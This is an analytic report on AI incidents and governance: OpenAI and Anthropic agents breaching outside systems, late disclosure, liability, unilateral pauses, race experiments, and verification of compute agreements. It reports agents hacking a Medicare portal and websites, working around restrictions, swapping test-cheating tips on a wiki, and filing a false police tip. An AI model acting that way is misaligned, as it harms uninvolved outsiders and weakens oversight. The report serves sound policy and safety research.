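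California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, roughly the value of the free computing credits METR used to study the Hugging Face attack alone. The total would be much larger if the court instead counted, for example, each person misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which would probably affect its behaviour more than small fines.

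### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. When that failed, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything.

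OpenAI reported the breach to the government on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about a day and a half later, and the news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Stage | Days | What could shorten it |
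|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | At most 54 | Closer monitoring of agents |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 | A legal deadline for notice |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | A known contact in each government |

A 15-day deadline that started when OpenAI recorded the breach would have saved at least two weeks, and prompt detection could have saved more than seven.

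Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could repair its own server, but OpenAI and most of the evidence were in the United States. According to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure and described the breach in a speech to the United Nations.

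In November Albanese's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. They include mandatory reporting within a fixed time and options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Such an offence could be useful because OpenAI says the breach was unintentional, and it is hard to prosecute a company for hacking if nobody there intended it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The regulator could fine a foreign developer that does business in Australia, but would find it harder to inspect that developer's tests in California.

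### A wiki and a police tip line

OpenAI's agents also spent about two months using DseWiki, a little-used German-language programming wiki, to swap tips on cheating in tests. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 edits. When the moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers pressured anyone.

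Anthropic's agents had accidents too. An outside partner built tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The attacked company had no part in the test or the error.

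*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes further actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both 2026) covered the aftermath. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little time, but a more convincing one could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

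### Late notice and distant regulators

None of these victims had agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but the Philadelphia police and the volunteers who run DseWiki had no reason to expect any dealings with an AI laboratory. They could not have negotiated prompt notice or compensation in advance, so the law would have had to provide for both.

Late notice can also cause harm. The weakness in the Medicare portal existed for at least 83 days before OpenAI told the agency, and anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI gave notice much faster in a case where it needed the repair itself. When its agents exploited a flaw in software that it ran internally, OpenAI told the software's maker one day after taking the compromised system offline.

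The Philadelphia case shows that notice can be slow even within one country. When harm crosses a border, the authority with the strongest reason to act may also have the least power over the developer. Australians may benefit if California wins its case, but they have no say in whether it settles. Australia is a close American ally, but proposals for an incident channel between the United States and China have to solve the same problem between governments that trust each other much less.

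A large market can partly overcome the problem. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki, but would not say when. Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked about other incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Nolan notes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose them.

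### How much the sceptics can explain

The direct damage in these cases was mostly small. Albanese said no personal information was believed to be affected, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Many of the agents also lacked the safeguards customers' versions have. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its misconfigured tests unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

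These are good reasons not to expect the same behaviour from every chatbot. They are less reassuring about testing, because developers need to switch off safeguards to find out what a new model can do. Each more capable model therefore puts outsiders at risk again if its test environment is not secure. Developers also cannot count on a model to stop when it discovers that a target is real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real.

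California sued under its existing laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, without a new AI statute, so sceptics can also argue that existing law was enough. But a lawsuit filed after the fact warns victims slowly, and this one has not yet produced a ruling. Existing law has helped Australia less, and its government now wants new powers.

AI developers disclosed only some of these cases themselves. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of agent runs, and Anthropic searched its records and notified the affected parties. Without those searches, the public might never have heard of either case. But Hugging Face discovered its own intrusion, and reporters exposed the wiki incident. Self-reporting also leaves out any incidents at developers that did not look for them.

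Outside investigators cannot yet fill that gap. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research see more than a thousand full transcripts, but it chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover a later attack by OpenAI's agents on the company's systems. METR stands by its findings but says it kept in mind that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

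The incidents show that harm from AI development can cross both organisational and national boundaries. The Hugging Face case is evidence for making developers legally accountable to outsiders, but American courts can do that without a treaty. The Medicare and wiki cases are better evidence for international rules, because the victims and the developer were in different countries. These cases don't rule out the possibility that most AI accidents harm only people in the developer's own country.

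These cases cannot show that a catastrophe would happen the same way. The agents were trying to get test scores or statistics, while a disaster might come from a deliberate attack or an engineered disease. A global disaster would also harm the developer, so its incentives would be different.

A run of minor incidents is not strong evidence of safety either. If 80 independent incidents of the same kind had all been minor, the data would still be consistent with a chance as high as 3.7% that the next one would be grave, at the usual 95% confidence level. More capable models could raise that chance.

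### Counting the harm and testing liability

OpenAI says that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. A common form should record when the incident began, when the developer noticed it, when the victims learned of it, which countries they were in and what safeguards were in place. It would also need a shared definition of an incident. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the gap between OpenAI's 80 incidents and 27 comes from secrecy and how much from different ways of counting. Developers should also report how many runs they searched, so that a company doesn't appear more dangerous just because it looked harder.

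Researchers could then estimate how much of the damage outsiders bear. If a breach costs a foreign agency $2 million in repairs and staff time and the developer $3 million in interrupted work, outsiders bear 40% of the total. That share falls to 20% if the developer has to repay half of the agency's costs. The developer's own losses can be substantial. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. Researchers should calculate the share that falls outside the company, which matters for liability, separately from the share that falls outside the country, which matters for international rules.

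Testing whether liability makes developers more careful is harder, because there are few developers and they may change their practices everywhere when one country changes its law. Researchers could compare a developer's precautions in work that a new law covers, such as products on sale, with its precautions in work the law leaves out, such as internal tests. They could do this with the EU's new product liability rules and Australia's planned legislation. Auditors could stage harmless escape attempts at unannounced times, before and after the law takes effect, and measure how quickly staff notice and stop them. Counting reported incidents instead would be misleading, because a company that fears lawsuits may look less hard for incidents. If staff got faster only in the work that the law covers, that would be a strong case for extending liability to internal tests and to victims abroad. If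 they got no faster anywhere, regulators would have more reason to require specific precautions before a test begins.

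## Does restraint by one developer change the outcome?

A developer can take precautions or slow down without waiting for a law. Whether that makes the world safer depends on whether its rivals follow its example, carry on as before, or use the time to overtake it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a promise to stop on its own if necessary, but in November it delayed a training run on its own.

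### The promise Anthropic dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It specified the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

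The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change from earlier versions to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

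This argument is strongest for a long pause by a company with a short lead. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation described there "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before anyone knew how rivals would react to a real pause. The promise also had some value while it lasted, because a developer that has bound itself to stop gives its rivals part of the assurance that players in a stag hunt need.

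In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, readers argue about whether companies with such policies had ever promised to pause alone. One notes that an early description of the policies discussed escape clauses. Another concedes this, but finds it odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as lapsing whenever other developers fail to delay.

In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate the work of leading research teams, it recommends that developers show that even the most powerful states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research and keep complete logs of its AI development at that stage, but it does not guarantee that it will meet the recommended standard. It promises to try to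 meet the industry-wide standards when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic's safeguards can be weaker if rivals go ahead without strong ones. A conditional promise like this can sustain an agreement but cannot start one, because if every developer waited until it was confident that the others already complied, none would go first.

### A six-week delay

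Nine months later Anthropic did slow down alone. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted better security around the model's weights and better alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

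StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

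None of this contradicts the reasoning from February. A company near the front can stop for six weeks without losing its place, so the delay shows that competition leaves some room for restraint. It doesn't show that a developer could stop for a year and keep its place.

### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

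The group's model simulates how AI speeds up its own development. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain how they estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding. They measure how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers, subtract 1, and extrapolate the trend in the result. An increase from 1.5 to 2 times normal speed therefore counts as one doubling, from 0.5 to 1.

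The estimate for the delay assumes that Anthropic's research continues. Staff can still test ideas in smaller runs, using the best model they already have, and the big run will benefit from those ideas when it starts. If the next model would make research 6% faster than the current one, getting it 42 days late would lose 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. If it would make research 50% faster, the same delay would lose 21 days' work. The loss therefore depends heavily on how much each new model contributes to building the next.

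Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to study waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They similarly attribute the small effects to researchers carrying on with an AI model only slightly behind the newest one.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
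|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The first two columns of results are Lifland's medians and the last is from Gould and Bostock. A wait that applies to every model causes more delay than one late training run because each wait slows the work on the next model. Even so, 126 days is about a third of a year, and Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast full automation of AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down much.

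The two-to-three-day figure measures only the change in dates, but a delay can have other effects. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft that would have given the model to a less careful developer. Alignment work could make the model safer whenever it arrives. The figure also understates the delay for any danger that first appears in the delayed model, since that model will arrive roughly six weeks late.

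A pause by the leading developer can delay the world's first dangerous model only until a rival builds one. If the nearest rival is four weeks behind and doesn't react, a pause of six weeks or six months delays that model by at most four weeks. The delay could be longer if the rival has been learning from the leader, and Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field".

Critics of the announcement mostly want more restraint. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. He still wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China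 that it is serious.

### Leading by example

Amodei thinks one company can change the others mainly because of what he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

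The evidence is his own recollection, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. A better example is the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI reports that frameworks of this type became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. One company's voluntary practice can therefore become binding on its rivals. But a company gives up far less by publishing a framework than by halting a training run, so rivals' willingness to copy the first is weak evidence that they would copy the second.

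Amodei says that Anthropic does more to raise other developers' standards when it leads, which gives it a reason to build powerful models quickly. Mowshowitz objects that this draws competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends a related plan, in which careful companies build as large a lead as they can and use it to work on safety just before AI becomes dangerous. He opposes campaigns that focus on asking companies to stop alone, but he still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Vitalik Buterin replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is effectively the same as openly trying to dominate, since both tell the supposed good side to accelerate. If several developers followed the plan, none would have much of a lead to use for safety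 work.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company announce a pause in its frontier training runs, on terms it chooses, and resume them if its pause does not lead others to pause. During the pause, it would move staff to alignment and product work. The proposal resembles the trial slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which does the leader little harm if the rival fails to respond. Irving admits that such a pause is not always easier to agree on than a simple one, because the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have responded.

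Amodei gave a minimum length for Anthropic's delay but did not offer to extend it if OpenAI or Google joined in. A rival that wanted a longer joint pause would have had no offer to accept.

### Asking everyone to slow down

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a way to link one developer's restraint to that of others. A developer whose model failed a safety evaluation would pause some of its work, and other developers would hear about it and pause related work too. They would all resume only after meeting safety thresholds.

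In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signers by September. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers wanted governments and companies to be able to choose a slowdown later, but did not ask for one straight away.

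Amodei went further in September by calling for an actual slowdown. The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
2. Democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace.
3. The United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the proposal, as Karpf notes. The White House Accord later called for similar steps on evaluators across the industry. This fits the idea that one company can lead the rest, though the Accord might have included evaluators even without Anthropic's commitment.

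The November essay turns the proposals into principles for a law. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve later ones. The government could also block a dangerous training run. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

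### A limit on how well models predict text

Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

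Suppose a model predicts a four-word text one word at a time and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, the same as if it had given every word 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid training a model whose perplexity is below a set value.

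A single number makes a breach easier to recognise than a phrase like "adequate safety" does. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four difficulties that Pachocki himself names: results are hard to compare across laboratories, the number does not correspond to any particular danger, it misses advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

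Larsen and colleagues add that developers could cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. In the example above, suppose that one word in a hundred contains a Z and that the model gives those words a probability of one in a million instead of 1/4. Its perplexity rises from 4 to about 4.5, although it is almost as useful as before.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the metric is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He added that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. This objection is serious because developers could keep advancing just as fast by a method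 the limit does not cover. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would help somewhat as one of several measures.

### Race games with people

None of these proposals has yet produced a joint slowdown that researchers could study. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han instead had pairs of people play a simple race game. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's current choice.

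- Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
- A Safe player earned 1 point against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe player earned 2.4 or 2.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round it had a 20% chance of ending, which gives an average of nine.
- The player further ahead at the end won 100 points. In a tie, each got 50.
- A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A loser kept the earlier points and faced no setback.

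These rules create a strong temptation, as the expected payoffs in a nine-round race show.

| What happens | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe (each gets) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe (each gets) | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One player chooses Unsafe once, the other never (the first gets) | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is little reason for restraint. At the higher levels, both players would gain from being careful, but a player can still win the race at little risk with a single Unsafe choice.

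Domingos and Han found no significant difference in players' caution between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, though they had expected more caution at the higher risk. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were 80% to 90% higher, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker.

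In Domingos and Han's experiment, players were more likely to choose Safe after their rival did, which gives some support to leading by example. However, the researchers found this pattern only after their planned tests had failed. They also did not assign the rivals' choices at random, so the experiment does not establish how much one player's restraint caused the other's.

### The same race with language models

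In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

Averages don't show much of the difference between how people and the models played. People's games fell into eleven common patterns, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two, both beginning with each side choosing Safe. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but not of what GPT-5-nano did. In races with three to five players, adding competitors did not consistently make the models more or less careful.

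Pham and colleagues doubt that every model understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Relabelling the options with meaningless letters also changed its choices. A low Unsafe rate is therefore weak evidence that a model would be a careful adviser to a company in a race, and it is no evidence of how the company itself would act.

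Both experiments leave out much of what makes AI development dangerous. A setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could also hurt rivals and bystanders. Players see each other's choices after every round, while laboratories can hide a training run for months. The players are also strangers playing for points, with no investors, regulators or chance to make promises. The games can help show which of these features changes people's behaviour, but the Unsafe rates do not predict what OpenAI or Anthropic would do.

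### Would rivals respond?

Anthropic's delay offers a first test of whether one developer's restraint changes what others do. Outside evaluators working inside the other laboratories could record the planned dates of those laboratories' large training runs before any further announcement, then compare them with the actual dates. If a rival postponed its run and gave Anthropic's delay as a reason in internal discussions, that would support Amodei's view of leading by example, whereas bringing the run forward would support the argument Anthropic made in February. One case would not be enough, because a chip shortage or a technical fault can also move a date.

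A pause on Irving's terms would be more informative. A company could pause for six weeks and offer to extend the pause for as long as a named rival also paused, with evaluators checking both. If the rival refused even though it could verify the pause, fear of being cheated would be a less likely explanation for the race. Researchers could also check whether other developers weakened their own policies after Anthropic dropped its promise in February. If they did, that would suggest that one developer's example can lower standards as well as raise them.

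Researchers could use the race game to test, at much lower cost, whether one player's restraint causes the other's. They could replace one player with a program randomly assigned to play Safe or Unsafe for the first five rounds. They could then make setbacks affect both players, or hide each choice for several rounds. If people responded to restraint with restraint only when they saw it immediately, a developer that slowed down in secret would have little influence on its rivals.

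## Can rival states check each other's restraint?

A state will match a rival's restraint only if it can tell that the rival is holding back. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives an example of what a state could gain or lose from a joint pause in AI development.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **State advances** | 3.2 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even when a state knows its rival is pausing, advancing in secret raises its payoff by 0.7, to 3.2. Inspections therefore have to catch a breach early enough for the other state to resume its own work, not just reassure both sides. Resuming would cut the cheat's payoff to 1, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%. The threat to resume is believable because a state gets more from racing (1) than from pausing while its rival advances (0.6).

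If fear of a disaster lowered the value of a secret advance from 3.2 to 2, the game would become a stag hunt. A state would then keep to the pause if it were more than 44% sure that its rival was doing the same, so inspections would only have to raise its confidence above that level.

### What inspectors could see

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that draw a lot of power and give off heat that satellites can detect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts the number of plants making advanced chips in 2023 at fewer than two dozen. The number of relevant researchers is also small. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks thousands or tens of thousands could plausibly advance the frontier.

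Better algorithms are much harder to detect. A discovery that halves the compute needed for some ability has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and a researcher can memorize it and take it elsewhere. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need to run a larger, more visible test.

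A developer could also hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller ones. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, and Ansari notes that in theory its developers could have disguised this as 58 runs of 10²² each. If they had spread those runs across several cloud companies, no company would have seen the whole run unless the companies shared records. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, linked at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier.

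### Which methods are ready

In April 2026 Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware measures. In June Scher listed 28 ways to verify limits on research, including many that involve people instead of chips. The table combines some of their findings.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Whether a declared data centre matches its description | Usable now | Labour-intensive, and not continuous |
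| Power monitoring | That large computers are running | Usable now | Cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Workload classification, which infers a chip's task from its activity | Whether chips are training AI | Usable now if the owner cooperates | Little evidence of how it copes with deliberate disguise |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Secret projects | Usable now | Fewer people know the secret if AI does the research |
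| Chip registry and location checks | Where chips are | Needs engineering | Owners may fake a location |
| Metering on the chip | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Proof of training | That a model came from the declared run | Needs research | Not yet secure or efficient enough |
| Joint cryptographic control | That no large run starts without every party's approval | Speculative | No prototype |

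Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several dozen servers could cover the world, and Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining the system over several years would cost less than $1 million.

To prove how it trained a model, a developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record which data it used in between. Inspectors could then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check that they got the same result.

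Workload classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but in conditions where nobody was trying to hide it. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 monitored clusters are running banned training, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both those clusters and the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the violators and about 50 of the other 990 clusters. More than four-fifths of its alarms would be false, so an alarm could help inspectors decide where to look but could not justify an accusation.

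Ansari finds that the measures a treaty would need most are the least mature. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the companies started now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, several years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research. China is also trying to make its own advanced chips. The more countries that can make them, the harder it will be to require metering everywhere.

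A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. Ansari therefore suggests aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than hardware that is impossible to break. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

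None of these devices would help with a data centre that inspectors do not know about, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies offer the best chance of finding one. Scher suggests copying a US financial programme that gives informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In a dictatorship, asylum for an informant's family might matter more than money. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse, but none has ever done so.

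Inspectors may also detect a secret laboratory when it tries to use what it has learned. If it discovers a better training method on a few hidden chips, it will want to apply the method on a large cluster, and most large clusters would be under inspection. Automated tools could check the training code there for unfamiliar methods without showing the code to a rival's inspectors.

AI could weaken the methods that work best today. If AI systems do the research, a secret project needs chips but few scientists, so there are fewer people to interview, recruit or reward. Scher also warns that a government could use many of these methods to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

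### How long a hidden run would take

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and a state secretly keeps 10,000 chips that can each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the smallest banned run would take 25 million seconds, or 289 days. If inspectors could visit every possible site once every six months, they would always arrive before the run ended.

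Now suppose that new chips are twice as fast every two years, and that the state can smuggle them to its hidden site.

| Years after the agreement | Run time with 10,000 of the newest chips | Run time if the number of chips also doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289 days | 289 days |
| 2 | 145 days | 72 days |
| 4 | 72 days | 18 days |

After two years, the state could start a run just after one visit and finish it before the next. Or it could use the faster chips to run a smaller site, which would be harder for inspectors to find. To finish in 289 days, it would need 5,000 chips after two years and 2,500 after four.

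But if inspectors recorded every advanced chip as it left the factory and tracked it afterwards, the state would have only the chips it had hidden before the agreement. The run would still take 289 days in year four, unless better algorithms had reduced the operations needed. Factory records would therefore be more useful than more frequent visits, and governments should start keeping them before they negotiate a limit, because a state that expects a limit has a reason to stockpile chips.

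### Why an agreement may have a time limit

Gan applies similar reasoning to a complete pause in capability research. In the model, a follower is six months behind a leader. If only the leader pauses, the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it at first gets 81% of its progress from what it learns from the leader, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, and total compute doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but the later the follower breaks the pause, the more chips it will have and the faster it can catch up. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so inspectors need a higher chance of finding a breach in any given month as the pause goes on.

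| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Monthly chance of detection needed | Each state's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.1% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.2% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.5% | 0.70 |

Racing gives each state a payoff of 1. At month 18.9, the cost of monitoring equals what the states gain from the pause, and after that they would rather race than pay for monitoring. Changing one assumption at a time moves this date considerably.

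| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also verify that both states do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

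The payoffs and costs are invented, so the dates are not forecasts, but the direction of the changes is more informative. In particular, closely matched rivals need better monitoring than a leader and a distant follower. In the last row, where the follower would catch up in only 4.4 months, halving the cost of monitoring would allow the pause to begin.

Monitoring at this level makes cheating unprofitable on average, but if a state cheats anyway, the chance of detecting the breach in time is only 32%, so 68% of breaches would succeed. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than either state in the example would pay for.

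A very dangerous technology can also make the threat to resume less believable. In one version of Gan's model, racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather let the follower pull ahead than join the race. The leader's threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. At the original cost of monitoring, the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

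The time limit also assumes that overtaking the leader for a while is valuable in itself. In Gan's figures, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause gets ahead, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after it restarts. The time limit further assumes that the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, faster catch-up would not create the temptation to cheat. The time to catch up shrinks only because compute grows, so an agreement could make it shrink more slowly by limiting new chips as well as research.

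### How an agreement might end

A state may refuse to join an agreement if it cannot see how to get out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute signed by China and the NATO countries, none of which can switch off another's chips. Finke recommends the following terms:

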